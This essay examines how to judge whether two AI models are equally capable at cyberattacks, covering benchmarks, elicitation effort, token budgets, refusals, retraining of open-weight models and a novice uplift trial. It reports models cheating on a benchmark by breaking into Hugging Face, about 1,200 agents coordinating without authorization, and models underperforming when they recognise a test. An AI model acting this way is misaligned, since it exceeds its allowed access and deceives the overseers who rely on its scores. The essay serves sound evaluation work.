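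Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its attempts on this benchmark, while Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released more widely, completed 16.6%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives an average of 28% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the successor to GPT-5.5. That average is close to Mythos Preview's score, but it comes from only 11 scenarios, far too few to show that the two models are equal within a useful margin.

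### GLM-5.2 on short tasks and long attacks

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, against older closed models. The results depended on the length of the task. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten attempts at The Last Ones.

| Open-weight model | Closest match on short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
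|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | As far as Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Not as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5 |

GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind the leading closed models on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the range. It resembled Opus 4.6 on short tasks at all four levels of difficulty, and still did when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and a budget 20 times as large. On the range, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled.

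AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. That is reasonable, but the short tasks have a similar problem at the highest difficulty, since only eight of the 70 are at expert level. The range result is less certain, but the ranges are closer to a real attack. One can claim that GLM-5.2 equals Opus 4.6 on short tasks of the kind AISI used, but the available evidence leans against that claim for whole attacks. Neither result shows GLM-5.2 to be level with Mythos Preview.

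The cause of the stall also matters. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill for one particular step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. A skilled attacker could make up for poor planning by giving the model its next task whenever it got stuck, and so might get nearly as much help from GLM-5.2 as from Opus 4.6, even though GLM-5.2 does worse alone.

Easier tests can hide a similar gap outside cybersecurity. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on its general index. But it had also tested both models on tasks from its own staff's work, an approach it had set out earlier in *How close is AI to taking my job*. People graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable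 5.2.

The tasks came from one organisation and involved research, so the 17-point gap is not an estimate of any difference in hacking ability. It does show that two models can tie on an index of many benchmarks and still differ greatly on open-ended work. Anyone who infers equal danger from equal index scores has to explain why there could not be a similar gap in cyberattack ability.

### Real phones and real software

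FrontierCyber gives a model a real target, such as a current phone, database or web service, and a goal, such as reading a protected file. The targets contain no planted flaws, and the model gets no hints about where to look. This tests whether the model can find flaws, develop exploits and chain them in a single task, on systems that keep many of their normal defences.

This realism makes failures hard to interpret. Testers who plant a flaw know that a solution exists and roughly how hard it is, but with a fully updated phone they don't know whether any model or person could reach the goal in the time allowed. Irregular judges models on the whole suite instead of on single challenges. It also estimates each challenge's difficulty in advance, revises the estimate after seeing how models do, and gives separate credit for partial progress. Even so, two models that fail a hard challenge may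 both be close to solving it or both be far from it.

With its cyber safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, but each success meant breaking into a system that people currently use. Irregular judged the model slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, and noted that GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws. Pointing to specific dangerous things the older model had already done is a good way to argue that a new model has not crossed a new threshold.

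Irregular's short tasks barely distinguished GPT-5.5 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models solved all 22 medium and hard tasks at least once, and their average success rates were within two points in each of three areas. The gap was larger on The Last Ones, which GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts in AISI's first tests and three of ten in a later round. AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol could take over the network consistently, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol therefore looks "slightly stronger" on the short tasks but much stronger on The Last Ones.

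### The Hugging Face break-in

The title of Epoch AI's article refers to an incident OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The attack used at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

Epoch AI argued the next day that the models' ability to do this should not have surprised people. Benchmarks had already shown that such models could find unknown flaws in real software, turn flaws into exploits and take over a simulated network. The article was written with hindsight, which always makes prediction look easier, but the results it cites are older than the break-in and cover the main abilities involved.

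Scheduled tests had not shown those abilities working together on live systems that belonged to someone else, with many agents involved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments coordinated without authorization. Benchmarks usually give one agent one task. Irregular had listed the lack of thorough tests of cooperating models as a limitation of CyScenarioBench. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* later cited a several-day intrusion by a swarm of agents as a reason to score whole operations.

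Two models that are equally capable alone may therefore perform differently in groups. If copies of one model share what they learn, while copies of the other repeat each other's mistakes, a thousand copies of the first will achieve far more than a thousand copies of the second. A claim of equal capability based on tests of single agents should cover only single agents until someone has tested larger groups.

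The break-in is strong evidence of what OpenAI's models can do, but weak evidence of how they compare with other developers' models. It involved two models, one of them unreleased, so outsiders cannot attribute the result to GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Nobody gave a rival's models the same computing budget, systems and number of days with their safeguards off. No other developer has disclosed such an incident, but that is not evidence that their models are less capable.

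The incident also affects how people should read benchmark scores, because a model that breaks into the scoring system may get full marks on tasks it cannot do. Testers who compare two models should check how each one succeeded, since a difference in willingness to cheat can look like a difference in skill. The cheating may itself take considerable hacking ability, so testers should report it separately and not simply count it as a failed task.

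### When a narrow test is enough

Testing on ranges and real systems is expensive. An attempt on The Last Ones that used 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6. At $204 per attempt, the 123 attempts in Mythos Preview's main ExploitBench run would have cost about $25,000. FrontierCyber also needs racks of phones and a way to reset every device to the same state. Short tasks with automatic scoring are easier to repeat hundreds of times, which a test of equality can require.

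People who rely on narrow tests may also ask why anyone should run broader, more expensive ones when both usually rank models in the same order. Mythos Preview triggered the most flaws in ExploitBench and also reached full control most often. GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek V4-Pro on both AISI's short tasks and The Last Ones.

A test can rank models in the right order and still misjudge the size of the gap between them. Over several years, scores on almost any two cyber tests will rise together because newer models are better at both. That correlation comes mostly from comparing weak models with strong ones. It may be of very little use for comparing two models released in the same month, the kind of pair that people most often call equal.

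A narrow test can still settle some questions:

- **A large deficit.** Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, triggered only five of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. A model that can't trigger a flaw can't exploit it. If serious elicitation doesn't change the result, this is enough to show that Haiku 4.5 is no more dangerous than Mythos Preview at this kind of attack.
- **A clear difference.** If two models differ by more than the margin on a sound test of an ability that matters for the decision, the claim that they are equal in that ability is false. Harder tests cannot rescue it.
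- **A minimum level.** A model that solves a set of expert tasks has the skills those tasks require, whatever else it can do.
- **A small update.** Irregular notes that saturated benchmarks can still detect when a model has become worse. They are less use for detecting that it has become better.

Testers can reasonably start with shorter, easier tests and stop if those show a clear difference. A tie near the maximum score is a reason to move on to longer, harder tests. A tie in the middle of the scale is better evidence that the models are equal, but only on the kind of task tested. If the decision concerns whole attacks, testers need to have the models attempt them.

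### Leaked tasks and private tests

Both narrow and broad tests can overstate a model's ability if it has seen the answers. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the solutions to 20 of them were in Birch's training data. Birch solves all 20 and 40% of the rest, for a total of 52. Alder has seen none of the solutions and also solves 52. The scores are equal, but on new tasks Alder would be 12 points ahead.

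ExploitBench is open to this problem because the flaws it tests are public and some have published solutions. Its scoring software changes certain values on each run, so an exploit copied from a website with fixed values will fail. Lee and Brumley counted 429 submissions with such fixed values, and none earned credit for them. A model may still remember the general approach that worked on a particular flaw, and they do not claim to have ruled that out.

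Tests on real software start with unpublished flaws, but once a vendor fixes a flaw and announces it, later models can look the answer up. In one FrontierCyber challenge, GPT-5.6 Sol found a bug fix that the software's developers had added to their public code 55 minutes before the test began. It used the fix as a lead and completed the challenge about five hours after the fix appeared. A model tested the day before would have had a harder problem because the fix was not yet public.

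Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time. Runs in June and September are not comparable under this rule, even if the tasks are identical, because the flaws may have become public in between. Many parity claims break the rule because they compare a new model's score with one that a rival published months earlier.

CyScenarioBench avoids leaks by building its scenarios from scratch and keeping them private. But because they are private, outsiders cannot check whether the tasks are realistic, the scoring is fair, or the tasks happen to suit one developer's models. A private test is most convincing when the tester is independent of both developers and publishes the number of tasks, their difficulty and the rules for success. The tester can also hold some tasks back for a later comparison.

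Private tasks can leak through testing. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the tasks there, so the developer should agree not to keep them or train on them. The tester can run an open-weight model on their own machines and doesn't need such an agreement. If only the hosted model's developer has had a chance to see the tasks, the tester should use new ones for the next comparison.

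## Giving both models their best chance

Testers can make a model look less capable than it is by putting too little work into bringing out what it can do, whereas leaked answers make it look more capable. Every score depends on the model and on the prompt, tools, computing budget and other effort used to test it.

Suppose Alder solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks in a tester's usual setup and Birch solves 30%. After a specialist spends two weeks improving each model's setup, both solve 55%. The first comparison follows an equal-effort standard, in which both models get the same setup. The second follows a best-effort standard, in which each model gets the setup that makes it perform best, within the resources of a stated attacker. The 20-point gap and the tie are both correct because the two standards measure different things.

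A claim about dangerous capabilities concerns what attackers could get from a model, so it requires testers to make their best effort to elicit those capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers partly on whether they can justify that their elicitation matches the efforts of potential attackers. One framework got only half marks because it listed methods such as prompting and further training without connecting them to any attacker.

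Equal-effort runs are still useful because they show how much of a gap comes from the setup. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range, but warns that a shared setup doesn't guarantee full elicitation. The setup may suit one model better than the other.

Seven choices make up most of the effort behind a score. Testers should record each of them for each model:

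| Choice | What to record |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The exact wording, and how many versions the testers tried |
| Tools | Every program and data source the model could use, including the internet |
| Harness | Its version, who built it, and which model they built it for |
| Token budget | The limit, the tokens used, the cost, and how many runs hit the limit |
| Attempts | The number per task, and whether the score is an average or the best result |
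| Refusals | How many runs the model refused, and which safeguards were on |
| Further training | The data, method and computing budget, or that there was none |

### Prompts and tools

Small changes in a question's format can change scores a lot. Gringras gave models the same questions with and without a list of possible answers, and average scores on most of the question sets changed by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Part of the change came from scoring, because the two formats needed different scoring methods. The list lowered scores on some sets and raised them on others, so testers can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

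A prompt can make two unequal models look equal if it gives away so much that both succeed, or so little that both fail. It can also create a false gap if the testers wrote it while working with only one of the models. Trying more prompts on one model than on the other can inflate the first model's score by luck. Suppose a model's true success rate is 30%, and a tester tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 100 tasks. If the results are independent, the best prompt will score about 8.5 points above the true rate on average. A model tested with one prompt gets no such increase. Testers can avoid this by choosing each model's prompt on one set of tasks and comparing the models on another.

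Tools can also hide or create a gap between models. Two models that would differ greatly with a debugger, a program for examining software as it runs, may both fail without one. Giving only one model the right tool can create a false gap. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, note that web browsing substantially improves results on tests of biological risk. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to browse better, but in most of their own comparisons its open-weight rivals had no browser. The non-profit SecureBio also tested one rival, DeepSeek R1, with browsing, and the specially trained gpt-oss still scored about 3 to 5 points higher.

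### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

The best-known example of a harness effect in 2026 came from *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), in which the consulting firm Booz Allen introduced a Cyber Weapon Index and ranked 18 American and Chinese models under common conditions. Each model controlled a real attacking machine and issued commands one at a time, with no menu of tools and no harness. The index averages two scores. One measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled software without seeing the source code. The other uses a live company network's own logs to measure how far the model gets in breaking into that network, with and without stolen credentials.

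| Model | Finding flaws | Intrusion | Index | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 | Full control |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 | Moving between machines |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | 37 | Full control |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 | First access |

Booz Allen then gave a Claude Sonnet model an attack harness and reported that the model "rivaled" Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* identified the model as Sonnet 5 and said the harness had closed a 67-point gap.

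That goes further than the evidence, because Booz Allen gives no score for Sonnet with the harness. If the harness helped only with the intrusion, even a perfect 100 there would give Sonnet an index of 50, because it scored zero for finding flaws. The word "rivaled" therefore probably refers to the intrusion alone. Mythos had scored 86 on the intrusion without a harness, so it had little room to improve, and the test might not have shown how much a harness would have helped.

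The result is reasonable evidence that an attacker with a good harness can get as far on this network with a weaker model as with Mythos alone. To show that the two models are equally capable, Booz Allen would have needed to give Mythos a harness too, and to use a network hard enough to reveal any difference between them. The firm says it does not know what open-weight or Chinese models could do with harnesses designed for them.

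Anyone who quotes Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) should give the date of the edition, because the original ranking went out of date almost immediately. According to Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, an addendum less than a week after the first release added a second model that reliably takes full control, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The addendum supersedes the first rankings where noted but leaves the original text unchanged. By 28 October, the *Cyber Weapon Index* covered 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 in first place, GPT-6.1 Sol in fourth and three models at the level that only Mythos had reached at first.

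Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and announced the index together with Guile, its new product for defending against autonomous attacks (Booz Allen, 2026). The firm benefits if readers are alarmed, which is a reason to be cautious about its prediction that most of the models would catch up within six months. It has less obvious reason to favour one American developer over another, so the ranking is less suspect. A bigger concern is that the report is unclear. The Next Web noticed that Booz Allen reports all nine frontier models scoring zero on a real, unseen flaw, then reports Mythos exploiting it.

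A harness can also lower a score. One harness that Gringras tested split each question between several copies of a model, usually without giving them the list of possible answers. Average scores on safety tests fell by 7.3 points, largely because the harness had changed the question. Testers should check what the model received before attributing a low score to the model.

### Token budgets and curves that cross

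Models usually do better with more tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which works out to about 5.4 points per doubling. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern on its cyber ranges, with no sign of a plateau.

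Some models gain more than others from a larger token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised this estimate from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 for models at the current frontier. The gap between the two estimates grew from about 80 minutes to about ten hours.

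Two models can even change places. Suppose Alder works efficiently but soon runs out of ideas, while Birch starts slowly and makes better use of a long run. With *T* as the budget in millions of tokens, their success rates are

Alder: 35 + 10 × log₁₀ *T*, and Birch: 15 + 30 × log₁₀ *T*.

| Tokens per attempt | Alder | Birch | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 35% | 15% | Alder ahead by 20 points |
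| 3 million | 40% | 29% | Alder ahead by 11 |
| 10 million | 45% | 45% | Equal |
| 30 million | 50% | 59% | Birch ahead by 9 |
| 100 million | 55% | 75% | Birch ahead by 20 |

A tester who used only 10 million tokens would wrongly report that the models were equal, and thousands of runs would only make the mistake more convincing. A parity claim has to hold at every budget that a relevant attacker might use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends looking at performance with both large budgets, which show what well-funded attackers could do, and small ones, which show what a model offers everyone else.

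GLM-5.2 produced a milder version of this on The Last Ones. AISI found that, on average, it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, but then stalled at step 11 while Claude Opus 4.6 continued. Uneven progress makes such crossings more likely. *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of the tasks in some sets.

Developers sometimes specify a budget when they compare models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, quotes Z.ai's claim that its model GLM-5.2 falls between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding "under similar token consumption". That condition makes the claim more precise, but it doesn't show which model would improve more with ten times as many tokens.

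Two models that get the same score using different numbers of tokens may not be equally capable. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.6 Sol as Its Most Advanced Cybersecurity AI* reports OpenAI's claim that Sol matches Mythos Preview with a third of the output tokens. If Sol gained 5 points each time its tokens doubled, three times as many tokens would put it about 8 points ahead. However, output tokens are only part of the total, since models also use tokens to read code and the results of their commands.

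Testers also have to choose whether to give both models the same number of tokens or the same budget. If Birch costs a tenth as much per token as Alder, the price of 10 million Alder tokens buys 100 million Birch tokens, and Birch leads by 75% to 45% instead of tying. Real price differences can be larger. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.6. Sanabria points out that Booz Allen's index gives no costs, so it doesn't show how models compare on the same budget.

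One way to choose a budget is to calculate the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This tends to be high at small budgets, because few attempts succeed, and at very large ones, because doomed attempts keep running. A budget in between is cheapest for an attacker with many easy targets. But an attacker who badly wants to break into one hard target may pay much more per success, so that budget doesn't show the upper limit of the model's ability.

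### How many attempts, and how long

A fixed number of tokens can go into one long attempt or many short ones. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A single attempt with 100 million tokens might succeed, whereas five attempts of 20 million each would all fail. If a tester gives Alder one long attempt and Birch five short ones, the models don't have an equal opportunity to succeed, even though they get the same total number of tokens.

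Separate attempts can work better than one long attempt for answering self-contained questions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that splitting a budget between parallel attempts helped most on tests where the model only had to give an answer, and least on tests where it worked in an environment that its actions changed. Hacking usually involves such an environment, so comparisons that use only short attempts will often hide the difference between a model that can sustain an attack and one that can't.

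The scoring rule can also change which model ranks higher. In Booz Allen's September table, GLM-5.2 took full control of the network and GPT-5.6 Sol did not, yet Sol had the higher intrusion score, 53 to 47. Sanabria reads the charts as showing that some models reached full control only occasionally, and that full marks required doing so reliably. GLM-5.2 was ahead on the best single attempt but behind Sol on overall progress, so which model is more dangerous on this network depends on how many tries an attacker gets.

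An average can include fewer runs at larger token budgets. In AISI's first chart of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the line for Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five from there to 100 million. To compare two models at 100 million tokens, readers need to know how many runs of each model got that far.

### Refusals

A refusal counts as a failure unless testers record it separately. Suppose Alder could solve 80% of tasks but refuses half of all tasks, while Birch refuses none and solves 40%. If the refused tasks are typical, both score 40%, and a tester who counts only successes would report them as equal.

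The same mistake can produce a large false gap. Wallace and colleagues report that the released gpt-oss scored zero on one written test of biological risk because it refused to answer. After training that rewarded it for complying, and further training in biology, it scored above the human experts.

When a model refuses a task, testers should try to get an answer rather than leave the task out of the score, because models tend to refuse the most dangerous tasks, which may also be the hardest. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI only had to repeat the refused tasks a few times. With closed models, testers may need the developer to switch off the safeguards. AISI and CAISI had that help in July 2026, when they compared leading American models with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, they disabled the American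 models' safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Testers who have only the public version of a closed model often can't establish an upper bound on its ability. OpenAI reports that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. The public version of Sol could therefore score below the public version of GPT-5.5 even though Sol is more capable. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates. OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive version called GPT-5.6-Cyber, which would be better for testing ability.

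Later editions of Booz Allen's index mark models that refused to attack without special authorisation from the developer. Grok 4.7 was one of them in October. A month later, it solved 18 of 100 hacking exercises on a private benchmark of websites and web services and placed fourth, according to BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026). The tasks differ, but it would have been wrong to read the model's refusal in the index as inability. For a claim about risk, testers should also report the result with safeguards on, since those are the capabilities most users can reach.

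### Why Booz Allen and AISI disagree about GPT-5.6 Sol

Booz Allen put Mythos 34 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI's results on The Last Ones had the opposite order. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Sol did best, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, and that both models nearly completed the attack. Booz Allen's text also refers to "Mythos-5", so a difference in version probably doesn't explain the reversal.

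Nor is the weight that the index gives to finding flaws. On intrusion alone, Mythos still leads by 33 points.

Chance could easily explain AISI's ranking of Sol and Mythos, but not the gap Booz Allen found. UK AISI and CAISI report, without naming the models, that the two best completed The Last Ones in 7 and 6 of ten attempts. If those were Sol and Mythos, the 90% interval for Sol's lead would run from −23 to +40 percentage points. AISI's result is therefore close to a tie, and Booz Allen's large gap still needs an explanation.

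Differences between the tasks may explain some of the difference in results. On AISI's range, the model starts inside a network with no active defenders. In Booz Allen's harder condition, it must break in from outside without credentials. The firm describes that network as defended, although Sanabria assumes that nobody was actively trying to stop the attacks. OpenAI's own tests are consistent with a real weakness here, since Sol could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without help.

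Differences in setup may explain the rest. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In its studies of large token budgets, it also used software that summarises earlier work when a run becomes too long for the model to hold in memory. Booz Allen gave the models no such software and does not report its token limit. If Mythos is better than Sol at keeping track of a long attack without this help, then removing it would hurt Sol more.

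Refusals may also have affected the results. Booz Allen reports that OpenAI's general model refused a task involving stealth, and that a version tuned for cybersecurity then carried it out. Booz Allen does not say how it scored refused runs or whether the model that refused was Sol.

To separate these explanations, someone would have to run both models on Booz Allen's network with safeguards off, once without a harness and once with AISI's software and token limit. Until then, Sol's result of 46 is a lower bound on its ability and can't support the claim that a well-equipped attacker could do less with Sol than with Mythos.

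### The gpt-oss study of 2025

In August 2025, before OpenAI published the parameters of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, to see what an attacker could achieve by retraining it.

They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch. They first removed the model's refusals. Then they trained it on biology questions, web browsing, faulty laboratory protocols and capture-the-flag tasks using reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by getting rewards for successful work.

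Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability level. Among open-weight models, gpt-oss was comparable to Kimi K2 on one biology test, slightly better than DeepSeek R1 on another, and within the margin of error on a third. It was significantly better than all the other open-weight models tested at fixing failed experiments. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the "High" level in either domain.

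The researchers did not train the rival open models, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what those models could do at worst. The asymmetry is acceptable for a no-more-dangerous claim. Let *a* be the score of gpt-oss after training and *b* a rival's score without it. If *B* is the rival's score after similar training, then *B* is at least *b*, so

*a* − *B* ≤ *a* − *b*.

If the trained gpt-oss exceeds an untrained rival by less than the margin, it would also exceed a trained rival by less than the margin. This argument relies on OpenAI having trained gpt-oss at least as well as an attacker could.

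The study does not show that gpt-oss and its rivals were equally capable, because the rivals might have been far ahead if they had been trained too. It also cannot show by how much gpt-oss exceeded them. Because it does not establish how dangerous the existing open models already were, it would be a poor basis for judging Kimi K2 or DeepSeek R1.

The model card supports the release with a different comparison. It reports that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues make the same point about the released gpt-oss without browsing, where neither side has had extra training. That comparison is fairer because the effort is equal, but it is weaker support for a release because gpt-oss might still gain more than its rivals from an attacker's training.

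Its figures are now out of date. In 2025 the researchers reported that the best models struggled to carry out complex cyber operations from start to finish, and within a year Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. But the method is still stronger than most later tests of open-weight models. AISI did not try to optimise its setup for GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Its finding that GLM-5.2 resembles Opus 4.6 on short tasks is therefore a lower bound for GLM-5.2, and an attacker who trains the model further may get better performance from it.

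### Kimi K3.1 Pro's missing training data

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. The weights became public on 4 November.

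For a hosted model, 81% would fairly describe what users can get, as far as this test can measure. Once the weights are public, it describes only the model as released, because users can easily find material about cyberattacks and train the model on it. The same model scored 90.5% when its training included that material, so 90.5% is a better working estimate for a determined attacker until someone tries to restore the lost ability and fails. Even that may be too low, because training aimed at hacking could make the model more capable than general training did.

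Filtering may still be worth doing. AISI notes that users can often easily reverse refusal training once they have the weights, because the model still has the underlying ability. Replacing missing knowledge takes data, money and some skill, which could keep novices from getting the stronger version for a while. But developers can't assume filtering has worked. OpenAI cut several sources of biology data for gpt-oss by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than expected from a similar model trained without those cuts.

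In November, BB Arena reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's best, had each solved 12 of its 100 exercises. This result doesn't establish that they are equally good at hacking. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +8 percentage points, which is wide when both models solve only 12%. The result also compares the models as released. Sol may have refused some exercises, and nobody had trained Kimi K3.1 Pro to recover what Moonshot removed, so either model could score higher if testers made their best effort with it.

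A better test would retrain the open-weight model on several budgets, such as $1,000, $100,000 and $1 million, and report its score after each. If both models are open-weight, they should get the same budgets, and testers should search separately for the training method that suits each. If the reference is a closed model, outsiders can't retrain it freely. Testers can use its ordinary best-effort score instead, because the comparison is one-sided, as in the gpt-oss study.

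### When a model holds back

All of this assumes that each model performs as well as it can in the test. A model may do worse when it recognises that it is being tested, whether or not anyone intended it to, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. The effect may differ between models. Suppose Alder and Birch would both succeed in 60% of real attacks. Alder also succeeds in 60% of test attacks, but Birch recognises the test and succeeds in only 40%. The testers would see a gap that doesn't exist in real use. If Birch would instead succeed in 80% of real attacks but dropped to 60% in the test, the two models would look equal even though Birch is more capable.

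More tokens may not help if a model is deliberately underperforming, since it can do so with any token budget. Testers can vary how artificial the task looks and see whether the score changes. They can also check the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognized the test, although a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. Training that rewards success on similar tasks makes deliberate underperformance harder to sustain, and a large jump in the score after very little training would suggest that the model already had the ability.

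If testers have good reason to think a model held back, its result can't serve as an upper bound on its capabilities, though the successes they saw are still evidence of what it can do.

### When to stop

AISI is working on what it calls "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks as its budget grows. For a parity claim, testers can tie the decision to stop to the margin:

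1. Before testing, fix the margin and describe the attacker's money, time and skill.
2. Run both models in the same setups. Then give specialists the same amount of time to improve each model's own prompt, tools and harness, and retrain open-weight models within the attacker's budget.
3. Stop improving a model's setup when, for example, three different kinds of change in a row have together added less than a quarter of the margin, on tasks that nobody used to choose the changes.
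4. Keep doubling the token budget until it reaches what the attacker could afford, or until the gain still to come is too small to change the verdict.

To estimate the gain still to come, let *g* be the number of points that the new model gains per doubling, *T* the budget tested so far and *A* the attacker's budget. The expected further gain is

*g* × log₂(*A*/*T*).

Suppose the margin is 10 points, and at 50 million tokens the upper end of the interval for the new model's lead is 3 points. An attacker could use 200 million tokens, which is two more doublings. If the new model gains 5 points per doubling, its lead could reach 13 points, so the testers have to continue. If it gains only 1 point per doubling, its lead could reach only 5 points, and they can stop. This calculation assumes that the reference model gains nothing further, which is the cautious assumption for a claim that the new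 model is no more dangerous. To claim equality, the testers also need to do the calculation with the two models' roles reversed.

A flat curve is a safe reason to stop only if the model already succeeds at some of the hard tasks. A tester who tried 5, 10 and 20 million tokens on The Last Ones and counted only completed attacks would have seen zero each time, and might have stopped just before 30 million, where models began to succeed. Partial progress, such as steps completed, gives some warning that more tokens could lead to success. When a model still fails every task, testers should test it with the full token budget an attacker would have.

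If the testers' money runs out first, they should limit the claim to the effort they made. For an open-weight model, they should also date the claim, because people will still have the weights when better harnesses and training methods appear.

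## Comparing what people can do with each model

A score from a specialist's best setup doesn't show what someone else would achieve with the same model. A novice may ask the wrong question, believe a wrong answer, or get a right one and lack the skill to act on it. Uplift studies measure how well people perform with a model, whereas benchmarks and autonomous tests leave out the user.

Few developers had reported such studies by 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) looked at seven developers and found a controlled trial only at Anthropic, with 8 to 10 people in each group.

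### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet.

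The participants first had four hours of training in how to use AI. They then worked alone for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told them how to do the tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

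Other results favoured the group with AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 steps. On 21 of these steps, more people in the AI group succeeded, but these results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

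### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The main result doesn't rule out uplift from AI. The interval for the ratio includes both a completion rate three quarters lower than the internet group's and one more than two and a half times as high. In percentage points, Newcombe's method gives a 90% interval from about −8 to +5. Anyone who had chosen a 10-point equivalence margin could therefore have declared the two groups equivalent, even though an extra five points would nearly double the completion rate.

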